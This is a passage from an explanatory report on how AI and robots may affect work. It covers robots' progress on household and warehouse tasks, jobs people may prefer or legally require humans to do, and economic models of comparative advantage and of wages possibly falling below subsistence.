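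| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work in a few places | Transporting a person inside a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and it pays | Picking and placing warehouse items, maneuvering underwater |

Robots are much better at getting around than at handling things. An error of 10 centimeters does no harm when a robot crosses a room, but it matters when the robot reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking earned the top grade even though it involves handling, because a company can design a warehouse around its robots. Amazon's Vulcan arm works at close to human speed in an area without people and requests help with the rare item it cannot manage. Furniture assembly was at the bottom of the table. The closest example was a robot at Berkeley that positioned one type of plank while a person drove all the screws.

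The robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain do not consider this the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot working at a third of human speed does almost seven hours' worth of human work, close to a full shift, and one working at a tenth of human speed does two hours' worth.

### Robots and household chores

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson challenged robot makers to complete 15 everyday tasks, divided into five categories with bronze, silver and gold levels. Most would be trivial for an eight-year-old. Three and a half months later the startup Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them, though Holson had expected the tasks to force researchers well beyond the methods of the time. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's robots completed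 the gold task in three categories and the silver in the other two. They turned a key in a lock, washed a greasy pan and got through a self-closing door. The two gold tasks they missed were physically impossible for them, in one case because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve.

The robots completed a task in 52 percent of attempts on average, and they took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on nearly all tasks. For most tasks, the company needed less than nine hours of training data, which it collected by having people repeatedly steer the robot through the task. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what a robot could do with only cameras and a simple gripper. He had expected spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch.

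Those few hours of practice were enough only because the model had already learned from many other robot tasks. A general vision-and-language model without that background succeeded at none of the tasks when Physical Intelligence gave it the same practice. The company concludes that Moravec's paradox comes from missing data. The web is full of text about mathematics, but nobody writes down how to move an arm to scrub a pan, because everyone knows how to do it and no one can explain it. If this is right, the paradox will disappear once someone collects the data.

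Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, pays people to film themselves and uses the videos to train its robots. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, contributors have uploaded more than 16 million videos, and another 30 minutes of footage arrives every second. In September 2026 Figure tested whether the videos help. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there without any new training, according to its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026). The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, as 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports. A model with the same task training but no human videos succeeded 9 percent of the time.

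The scoring was strict. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a robot got no credit for a partly finished chore, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. But as Salvador (2026) explains in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the robots had practiced these three chores elsewhere. Only the homes and the objects were new. Figure also ran the test itself, and some competitors dismissed it. According to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), others in the industry say the model cannot generalize at all.

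That seems too harsh, since the comparison with the 9 percent model is informative even if Figure picked chores that suited it. But 56 percent on three practiced chores is a poor guide to housework in general. In April, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported Stanford's estimate that robots still failed at roughly 88 percent of household tasks.

Two other companies have cut the practice a robot needs. In August 2026 the startup Generalist announced a model that can do a new task after one human demonstration, according to Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter run by the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Soon afterwards Skild AI said its S1 model could learn tasks lasting up to ten minutes from a single video. Eight months earlier, Physical Intelligence had needed 176 successful runs to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out.

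Progress of this kind may come in jumps. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues trained robots partly on recordings of people. The recordings helped only after the model had learned from a large and varied enough set of robot data. A company that tried human video with a smaller set of robot data could have wrongly concluded that the video was useless.

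### Four separate obstacles

The winner of the 100-meter sprint at this year's World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing finished in 8.86 seconds, well under the human world record. The fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds. Sprinting speed has little bearing on most physical jobs, because the objects people handle at work move, unlike the ground under a runner. A pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water each respond differently to a grip, and a robot has to predict how. Theophile Gervet, the president of the robotics startup Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that manipulation is the unsolved problem that "unlocks 90% plus of the value".

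A robot can be good at manipulation and still be unable to transfer the skill to new objects or places. A Dyna Robotics robot folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial laundries in three months, and customers accepted 99 percent of them. Rivière and Denain note that the towels were simple and uniform, unlike the contents of a family's laundry basket. A reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse take about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute. The robot's maker had to train it to pick up each new product the warehouse stocked, though the company said this took only five minutes.

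Transfer matters because ordinary automation has already taken most of the tasks that never vary. The humanoids at work today mostly do jobs with slightly too much variety for a conventional machine. Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck. Figure's and Generalist's results are the best evidence that it is easing, but Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, says it is still hard for a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zipper to handle one with buckles.

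Long jobs are difficult for robots even when each step is easy. If a robot gets each step of a 100-step job right 99 percent of the time, it will complete the whole job without an error only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, that rises to 90 percent. Robots can improve on these odds by noticing their mistakes and trying again. In one of Figure's videos, a robot missed a toy, changed its angle and tried again, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). But that job took about a minute and a half, whereas a mechanic may spend a day rebuilding an engine. Robots also have short memories. Their sensors can produce a terabyte of data a day, and Physical Intelligence's latest model remembers at most 15 minutes of what it has done.

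Gervet hopes to leave the long-range planning to general AI models, which can already work on software for hours. Anthropic has tested a version of this in which a general model supervises a specialized model that moves a robot's arm. On tasks the specialized model could already do, the pair did worse than the specialized model alone, although the best supervisors came close. The strongest supervisors did help on tasks it could not do alone. Dividing the work therefore looks feasible. But people assembling a kitchen often change the plan because of something they felt while tightening a screw, and it is unclear how well two separate models could do that.

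Better AI does not fix hardware problems such as overheating motors. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it must stop for about 10, according to an analyst cited by Understanding AI. A few of Agility Robotics' robots began to fall over whenever they crouched. After thousands of steps, a circuit board in the leg had started to flex, which disconnected a cable until the robot stood up again. Legged robots are particularly hazardous because most of them fall if they lose power. The startup 1X, which plans to put humanoids in homes, is excluding families with young children from this year's tests.

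Factories can work around some of this. In a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, Salvador reports. BMW had to add safety barriers and partitions and improve the plant's 5G coverage.

### Will robots take as long as self-driving cars?

Understanding AI expects overcoming all these problems to take many years, perhaps decades. It compares robotics today with self-driving cars in 2015. That year Chris Urmson, the head of Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never get a driver's license. Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president thought owning a car would be going out of fashion by 2025. In 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, runs robotaxis in 11 cities,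 but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2024 that new technology rarely goes from a laboratory demonstration to a working robot in under ten years.

The comparison with self-driving cars could be too pessimistic about robots. A robot that drops a towel hurts no one, so companies can start selling robots before the machines can handle every unusual situation, whereas a self-driving car has to be safe from its first trip. The comparison could also be too optimistic, because driving is mostly navigation, which robots are good at, and self-driving cars were still slow to arrive. Their history best supports expecting a long delay between the first impressive demonstration and widespread use. It does not show that robots will be slow to gain new abilities, or that drivers' jobs are safe. Drivers are now among the most exposed workers on Anthropic's robot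 index.

The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026), a late-November briefing, expects humanoids to arrive relatively soon and suggests that they may enter homes first. It does not expect them to replace workers en masse yet. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026) summarizes the magazine's view that they are still too unreliable, fragile and expensive for that.

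Homes are far messier than factories, but they have some advantages as a place to start. An owner who is out all day does not care if the robot takes five times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot able to do laundry and cleaning with more than 90 percent reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000. A household that pays a cleaner $175 a week would recover that in about two years. 1X is already taking orders for its NEO robot at this price, although remote human operators will need to help it with harder chores. Figure's 56 percent is well short of 90, but it was 9 percent without the videos.

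If home robots do come first, they will initially replace little paid work other than cleaning, because most housework is unpaid. The people who steer these robots remotely are also doing a kind of residual labor, but it is less secure than the work it replaces, because someone in another country could steer a robot in Boston.

In *The jagged frontier gets a body*, Candelon and Asséo (2026) expect physical AI to spread task by task. This fits the evidence better than a sudden wave of humanoids or a long standstill, and it also fits the economics. Historically, the robot itself has made up well under half the cost of putting one to work, and the rest has gone on things like setting it up for each new job. Cheaper hardware therefore reduces the total cost less than the fall in the robot's price suggests, but robots that are better at applying what they learn in one job to the next could reduce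 it a lot.

### Which physical work looks most durable

Machines will master some physical tasks before some mental ones. Robots already drive taxis, pick warehouse orders and inspect undersea cables, while AI still trails experts at judging research proposals. Physical jobs will probably last longest where every case is different, nobody can rearrange the workplace to suit a robot, and a mistake can injure someone.

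Variety protects workers less than it did a year ago, since Figure's robots coped with unfamiliar bedrooms more often than not. But if data is the bottleneck, rare tasks are better protected than common ones. Millions of people can film themselves folding towels, but few will ever film themselves replacing a corroded valve behind a 40-year-old boiler. Plumbers and mechanics spend much of their time on problems like that.

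Construction sites change every day, and robots there mostly do single steps such as bricklaying or demolition. Rivière and Denain point out that poor transfer to new settings is tolerable in a warehouse but not on a building site. Employers might get around this by moving work off site. Making wall panels in a factory, for example, turns part of a construction job into a manufacturing job, which suits robots much better. Repairs to existing buildings are harder to move.

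Robots must be more reliable when their mistakes can injure people. Folding 99 percent of towels correctly is good enough for a laundry, but a care robot that helps residents out of bed 20 times a day and succeeds 99.9 percent of the time would still fail about once every 50 days, and each failure could break a resident's hip. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry laundry and coffee while the human staff keep residents company and watch their moods. They argue that even this division of work depends on progress in robot safety. Self-driving cars suggest that high standards delay automation without preventing it, since Waymo's cars now crash less than human drivers where they operate.

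Nurses, surgeons, power-line repairers, plumbers and firefighters look safer from automation than most. Warehouse pickers, delivery drivers and laundry workers look the least safe, and cleaners are somewhere in between.

We can be fairly confident that people will do most repair, construction and hands-on care for the next five years or so. Even if a breakthrough came tomorrow, companies would need years to test and manufacture the robots, and robots still do very few tasks more cheaply than people. Black (2026) notes in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that Agility Robotics has shortened charging times, but that high costs still hinder wide adoption.

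Forecasts beyond ten years should be held with low confidence. Even experts have misjudged robots, with Urmson expecting too much of his machines and Holson too little. Most of the evidence on robots comes from the companies that sell them, partly because independent testing is expensive. Shared tests have problems too. In RoboArena, where volunteers compare robot models, some teams often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, according to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*. Anthropic's projection that robots will take decades to compete with people on cost assumes that past price trends continue, but Figure alone has committed more than $1 billion over 12 months to data and computing in the hope of departing from past trends. Someone who trains as a plumber today can probably count on work into the early 2030s, but there is no good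 evidence on whether the trade will last until they retire.

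## Which work might stay human because people want or require a person?

Some work might stay with people even after machines can do it better and more cheaply, unlike plumbing, which is safe only until a robot can do it. The economist Daniel Susskind describes three limits to automation that could survive AGI. Comparative advantage can leave people some tasks even if machines are better at everything. The other two limits concern how the work is done rather than how good the result is. Preference limits apply where buyers like a person to do the work, and moral limits apply where people believe a person ought to do it.

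Chess is Susskind's clearest example of people preferring a human. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov hoped that a person and a computer together would keep beating any computer alone. By 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero was so strong that a human partner probably added nothing. Chess became more popular anyway, because people enjoy watching what a human mind can achieve.

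Susskind thinks many professionals are too quick to claim that clients' preference for a person will protect their jobs. Accountants used to offer a personal touch, but many of their clients only wanted a finished tax return and now use software. A preference protects a job only if people value the human contact itself. Someone who is dying, for example, may want a companion who feels some of their distress, and a machine that only detects it would not be enough.

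He doubts that either limit is absolute. Few patients would insist on a human doctor if AI became much better. Moral objections last only if they don't depend on how well AI performs. People who want human judges because they explain their rulings well would have a reason to switch once AI explains them better. People who think only a human may judge another human would still object.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about automating 940 occupations. According to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, respondents accepted automation for about 30 percent of occupations today, and for 58 percent if AI were better and cheaper than a person. According to a summary from Victoria University of Wellington, respondents still rejected automating a small group of occupations because they found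 it morally repugnant.

### Human involvement as the scarce good

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas expects that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will have money left over and spend more of it in what he calls the relational sector. This includes teaching, care, hospitality, crafts and live performance, where the buyer is partly paying for a person's involvement.

Imas's precedent is farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. Richer people already buy more human attention. The top fifth of US households spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the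 gap is much wider for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

One weakness of this precedent is that people who left farms moved into work that machines could not do, while Imas's argument requires them to move into work that machines could do but buyers prefer people to do. He offers Starbucks as an early sign of this shift. The company automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. But its chief executive credited ceramic cups and better seats as well as handwritten notes, and of these changes only the notes require a person.

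Imas also has evidence that people want things more when others can't have them. In an experiment he ran with Kristof Madarasz, buyers offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of other people couldn't buy it. The buyers were anonymous, so they were not showing off. He and Graelin Mandel then auctioned art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and that of an AI-generated print by 21 percent, apparently because people assume that AI could always make another.

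This helps artists, but a taste for scarce things doesn't necessarily benefit workers. The AI prints gained value from scarcity too. The economist Philip Trammell lists other scarce things, including natural beaches and historical artifacts, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He also points out that rich people can compete for status by owning companies or by being richer than their rivals.

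### The dispute over the human touch

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a model of growth after AGI, assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. In his model, jobs that need a human touch just take more compute to automate. He imagines an AI that matches the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks whether people would still insist on a human. He also asks whether they would keep a sick child away from a superhuman diagnostic system because it lacked warmth.

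Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that no amount of compute could replace athletes, because people watch sport for human struggle and achievement. They seem clearly right. Robots that can outrun sprinters do not threaten sprinters' careers, because a race between people is a different product.

Restrepo's argument is stronger for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well. Therapy is a harder case because some clients want relief from anxiety, while others want another person to know and care about them. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, argue that clients value a therapist as someone who chooses to pay attention to them. But they acknowledge that people form emotional bonds with chatbots such as Replika, and expect the preference for humans to be weaker in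 companionship than in professional care.

Restrepo and his discussants disagree less than they seem to. Restrepo expects that hospitality and live performance may remain human work because the compute needed to automate them would be better used elsewhere. His discussants accept that the economy could keep growing without athletes' labor.

### Work that the law reserves for people

Since August 2025, Illinois law has allowed only licensed professionals to provide therapy, even to clients who would prefer an AI. These professionals may use AI for paperwork, but AI may not treat clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. Violators face fines of up to $10,000.

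California has a narrower rule. Since January 2025, a health insurer there may not let AI alone refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A physician or another qualified clinician has to make that decision.

One reason for such rules is accountability. A doctor can lose the right to practice, and a corrupt judge can go to prison, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. Compensating victims doesn't require a human professional, since a company can pay damages when its AI makes a mistake. McGurk and Khachaturov observe that the law, not the market, reserves this work for humans. They also warn of "liability laundering", in which a person takes the blame for what a machine decided.

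A legal requirement that a person sign off on decisions may create very little work. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna, helped by software, had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figures are right, the rejections took about 100 hours of doctors' time. The Illinois law protects far more work per client because it reserves the whole conversation for a person.

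### What people pay when the money is real

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay extra for human creative work. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it.

The premium is much harder to find when people have to spend their own money. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story by GPT-4. Half believed that the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and the others knew it was by AI. Readers then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. The AI label lowered their ratings of the story by a modest but clear 0.28 standard deviations. The label made almost no difference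 to how much they would pay, about 18 cents in both groups, or how long they would work. Even readers who said they valued human writing more did not pay more for it.

These readers were already halfway through the story, and the label might have mattered more if they had been choosing one to start. In one exercise described by Columbia Business School, participants valued AI-labeled art 62 percent less than human-made art, but the human label raised a work's value only when the work appeared next to AI-labeled art.

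In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a market with 1,025 participants and more than 1,600 computer games to find out what happens when the AI's product is better than the human one. Human designers improved a basic game over three rounds by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, and they could play each version before changing it. The competing AI designer got one attempt and could not test its game. Other participants then bid to play the improved games instead of the basic ones.

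In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those of amateur designers. Games by professionals, such as game developers and graphic designers, drew offers closer to the AI's but still lower. Buyers also found the AI's games more creative and more fun. Both groups of designers had expected their games to draw higher offers than the AI's, the amateurs by 9 cents and the professionals by 17.

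Telling buyers who designed each game did not help the human designers. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the humans' games when buyers did not know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether buyers knew that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

This is the best available evidence against a general preference for human products, but AI wrote the code for every game, including those that people designed. Mandel and Imas found that even slight AI involvement sharply lowers what people bid for art, so buyers may have thought of all the games as AI products. The games were also cheap, and the designers were strangers. Someone who won't pay six cents more for a human-designed game might still pay much more for a human nurse, which none of these experiments tested.

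### When buyers cannot check who made it

In late 2024, 11,123 people took an online test in which they judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI. The median score was 60 percent, not much better than guessing. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed the answers and found that people tend to attribute pictures they like to humans. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if they had chosen it as their favorite, after accounting for differences between people and between pictures. It is unclear whether liking a picture led people to think a human made it, or the reverse.

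Sellers of AI work can profit from a preference for humans if buyers mistake it for human work. Even among respondents with the most negative opinions of AI art, 47 percent of favorites were AI-generated. In every opinion group, between a third and two-fifths of people picked an AI-generated favorite that they thought a human had made. The game buyers couldn't tell the difference either, giving the AI's games a 59 percent chance of being human-designed and the human-designed games a 58 percent chance.

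Audiences can see that a live performer is human, but a novelist or illustrator needs other proof that a person did the work. McGurk and Khachaturov expect buyers to rely at first on makers they know personally, and later on certification bodies. Digital records can already show how someone edited a file and whether they used AI tools, but not whether a person's judgment shaped the result. Certification could also hurt the workers it is meant to protect. An employer might use it to justify constant monitoring, and a platform that controls the certificates could keep most of the extra money buyers pay for human work.

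### How many jobs, and who would pay

Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans in education, care, hospitality and similar fields, around 30 percent of US workers. This is a very generous estimate of the demand for humans as such, since most of these people have jobs because no machine can yet run a classroom or bathe a patient. Trammell uses a much narrower measure, the arts, entertainment and recreation sector, which makes up 1.1 percent of US GDP and pays wages equal to less than 0.6 percent of GDP. That leaves out many people whose customers want a human, such as therapists and many of the musicians who play in bars. The economist Adam Ozimek points out in an interview published by EIG (2026) that bars all over the country still hire live bands, including terrible ones.

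Today's small share need not stay small. Trammell begins with the best case for labor, in which satisfaction u depends on machine-made goods K and human performances L:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and performances only 1. But as machines produce more and more, each additional good adds almost no satisfaction, while the number of performers stays fixed. Prices depend on how much satisfaction one more good or performance adds, so almost all spending eventually goes to the performers.

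Trammell doubts this will happen, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that singers would one day earn nearly all income, since people want only so many horses and yurts. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that the rich have probably bought more human performances than the poor since the Dark Ages, yet spending on performers is still close to zero even though we are hundreds of times richer. Imas answers that most people were too poor for their taste in human-made things to matter much. He also claims less than his critics sometimes suggest. He argues that labor's share of income may fall but will remain substantial.

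Trammell's other main objection is that watching human performers takes time. Going to a human concert means giving up an evening of whatever entertainment AI has come up with by then, and if that is good enough, people might skip the concert even if it were free.

Customers' time also limits how many people such work can employ. If half of all adults worked 35 hours a week in one-to-one services such as personal training, the average adult would have to spend 17.5 hours a week as a customer. If each worker served ten people at once, as in a fitness class, the average adult would have to spend 175 hours a week as a customer, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Handmade goods avoid this limit because the buyer doesn't have to be there while the potter works. Caring for small children and frail people can also provide many hours of work without requiring working adults to spend time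 as customers.

If AI takes most other jobs, people who have lost their wages will have little to spend on things like handmade suits. McGurk and Khachaturov expect the customers to be mainly rich people, including those who profit from AI, and institutions that need someone to be accountable. They think this market may pay well but support few livelihoods. Governments could employ many more people, as they already do in schools and hospitals, but those jobs would depend more on taxes and politics than on people's preference for human service.

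### Can a worker hold a buyer up?

Nobody else can give a Taylor Swift concert, so Swift can charge as much as fans will pay. A bar that wants live music can hire another band if one asks too much. As in Mohseni's model, buyers who want a human, but not a particular one, have more bargaining power than the sellers unless the sellers organize.

Trammell's formula can also be used to calculate what organizing would achieve. The table below assumes that the supply of human performances stays fixed at one unit and that everyone has the same tastes and budget. In the last column, all performers stop work.

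| Machine-made goods | Performers' share of spending | Satisfaction lost in a total walkout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 52% | 6% |
| 10 | 99% | 6% |

In the last row, performers receive nearly all spending, but buyers would lose only 6 percent of their satisfaction without them. If performers walked out, a buyer with ten units of machine-made goods would give up about seven to get the performances back, because the last seven add so little satisfaction. A walkout could therefore win performers a great deal of property that buyers hardly need. Performers would find it much harder to force buyers to accept something they strongly opposed, such as giving up control of the economy.

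Licensed professionals have more bargaining power over their customers, because the law stops buyers from replacing them with machines. If every therapist in Illinois refused to work, no AI company could legally offer therapy in their place. But US antitrust law generally forbids therapists with their own practices from fixing prices, and the state could repeal the licensing rule. Legislators would be more tempted to do so as therapists raised their prices and AI improved.

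## Does comparative advantage guarantee people work at a living wage?

People might also keep jobs where nobody prefers a human and no law requires one, because AI is worth more in other uses. This argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each task should go to whoever gives up least by doing it. The principle is true, but it guarantees people much less than optimists sometimes suggest.

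### Ricardo's principle

The English economist David Ricardo explained comparative advantage in *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of his 1817 book *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In his example, England needs 100 men for a year to make a certain amount of cloth and 120 to make a certain amount of wine. Portugal needs only 90 for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal is better at both, yet it gains by making wine and buying its cloth from England. If they swap the wine for the cloth, Portugal gets the cloth with the work of 80 men instead of 90, and England gets the wine with the work of 100 men instead of 120.

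The same reasoning applies to people and AI. Suppose in one day a unit of compute, with whatever robots it needs, can write 1,000 legal briefs or make 100 care visits, while a person can write one brief or make one visit. Each visit the AI makes means ten fewer briefs, while each visit the person makes means only one fewer, so the person should make visits. Each visit the person makes frees enough compute for ten more briefs.

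What the person earns depends on the price of compute.

| Daily rent for a unit of compute | Cost of an AI brief | Cost of an AI visit | Most a person can earn in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | 1 cent | 10 cents | 10 cents |

When compute rents for $1,000 a day, no client will pay a person more than $10 for a visit, because an AI visit costs $10. Nobody will make visits for less than $1, because they could earn that by writing a brief. The wage settles between these limits, depending on how many clients want visits and how many people are available. If the rent falls to $10, both limits fall a hundredfold, and the person can earn at most ten cents for a visit. The person's comparative advantage is unchanged, since neither the person nor the AI has become better or worse at either task. The wage would fall just as far if the rent stayed at $1,000 and the AI became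 a hundred times as productive at both tasks.

Ten cents would be enough to live on if everything else became cheaper too. Ten cents still buys ten briefs, as $10 did before. But people also need food and housing, which take land and energy, and cheap compute does not necessarily make those cheaper.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, derive a general rule for when people drop out of work altogether. In its simplest form, with one kind of worker, people have jobs only if

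(human output ÷ AI output, on the task where people compare best) > (lowest wage people will accept ÷ rent of an AI)

In the care example, the left side is 1/100, so someone who won't work for less than $50 a day will find a job only if compute rents for more than $5,000. The full rule also includes how well people coordinate with colleagues. Someone who is worse than AI at every task can still be worth hiring if they help the rest of the firm work better together, but only while AI is worse at this than they are.

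### The case for well-paid work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) described a venture capitalist who types faster than anyone else but still hires a secretary, because an hour of typing is an hour not spent on deals. Smith argued that limited compute could protect human jobs in the same way that the venture capitalist's limited time protects the secretary's. AI needs compute and people don't, so the owners of compute will have to choose what to use it for, however much of it exists.

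Smith reposted the full essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026. In his main example, a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would forgo $1,000 of value, so the human doctor gets the work, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in the appointment. The doctor might also be well paid. Smith writes that if income per person reached $10 million, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 to see a doctor.

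The usual objection is that compute will become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI, so the opportunity cost of using it rises without limit. That follows only if compute is hard to expand as well as finite. Bread is finite too, but its price does not climb as a country gets richer, because farmers and bakers can make more of it. If companies can supply another unit of compute for $10 a day, competition will push the rent toward $10, however rich their customers are.

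He does give a reason to think it will be. The cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law. Energy prices have changed little over time, so something specific to chipmaking must be causing the increase. But a more expensive factory can still produce computing power more cheaply if it produces enough, and the world's supply of compute has been doubling every few years.

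Smith claimed only that good jobs were possible, not that they were guaranteed, and the main exception he named is competition for energy. Compute limits only AI, but people and AI both need energy. If companies could turn more energy directly into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford fuel or food. Similar things have happened in other markets. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leaves nearby households short, and growing cash crops for export probably worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s. Smith expects governments to step in before AI causes comparable shortages. In the preface to the 2026 repost, he calls for some kind of legal limit on the land and energy that data centers can use. Such a limit would protect wages by keeping compute scarce, so in this version of his argument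 good jobs depend on politics as well as on comparative advantage.

Ricardo's trade example has the same weakness, and he pointed it out. If English capital and labor could move freely, he wrote, it would be better to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. Making two lots of each takes 360 men if the countries specialize, but only 340 if Portugal makes everything. England kept its cloth trade because people are reluctant to leave home and owners are nervous about sending their money abroad. Nothing similar protects human workers from AI, because a landowner can lease a field to a data center instead of a farmer without moving or sending money abroad.

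### How wages could fall below subsistence

Matthew Barnett expects this competition for resources to prevail eventually. His essay for Epoch AI, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), treats AGI as an addition to the labor force. If AI workers multiply much faster than the other things production needs, each extra worker, human or AI, adds less and less to output.

A formula with one fixed input shows how this works. Let output Y depend on technology A, the number of people H, the number of AI workers R, each as productive as a person, and a fixed amount of land T:

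Y = A × (H + R)^0.9 × T^0.1

The wage is what one more worker adds:

wage = 0.9 × A × (T ÷ (H + R))^0.1

Land could also stand for minerals, energy or anything else that investment cannot increase. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a formula of this kind and also gives the fixed input a tenth of all income in its simulation. Everything in the table starts at 1, and then the number of workers increases while land and technology stay the same.

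| Workers, human and AI | Wage | Rent for a plot of land | Land that a day's wage can rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 63 | 1/100 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 501 | 1/1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 251,000 | 1/1,000,000 |

The wage measured in goods falls slowly. A thousand times as many workers only halve it, and doubling A would restore it. This favors the optimists, since AI could plausibly improve technology that much. But the land a day's wage can rent (last column) falls to a thousandth of what it was, whatever the value of A, because better technology raises wages and rents in the same proportion. People could still eat if farmers learned to grow the same food on a thousandth of the land, so in this economy their survival on wages depends more on progress in growing food than on progress in general.

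Korinek and Suh find that even a small fixed input can change the long-run outcome. In their simulation, wages peak after about ten years, and after about 25 years labor is no longer scarcer than the machines that can replace it, even though some tasks always remain that only people can do. They also show that AI research could speed up technology enough to raise wages again. They think both forces are probably real, but they have no model that combines them.

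Barnett's near-term argument is about factories and roads instead of land. Doubling the US railroad network would take enormous effort and a long permitting process, while compute doubles every few years, so AI workers could crowd the existing infrastructure. He warns that this argument may mislead, because AGI would also build infrastructure and do research, and he thinks wages could well hold up for many years after AGI arrives. His long-run argument is that technology cannot improve forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He argues that once progress slows, wages will depend on scarce resources.

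He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These are guesses, and his argument is better support for the claim that wages will fall than for when they will. Growth must stop at some point in the next 30,000 years, but we can infer little from that about this century.

Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce, and populations grew until most workers' pay barely covered food. In purely economic terms, "the marginal human was dispensable", according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). But wages had a floor, because when they fell below subsistence, people died, labor became scarcer and wages recovered. AI workers would remove that floor, because their owners can keep them running as long as they earn more than their upkeep. If an AI outperformed people at everything and ran on 10 watts, while a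 human body needs about 100, an employer with limited energy would do better to add another AI than to feed a person.

People would not necessarily go hungry if wages fell below subsistence. Barnett, whose forecast covers only what people could earn by working, is fairly optimistic about their lives after AGI because they could live on investments, public benefits and charity.

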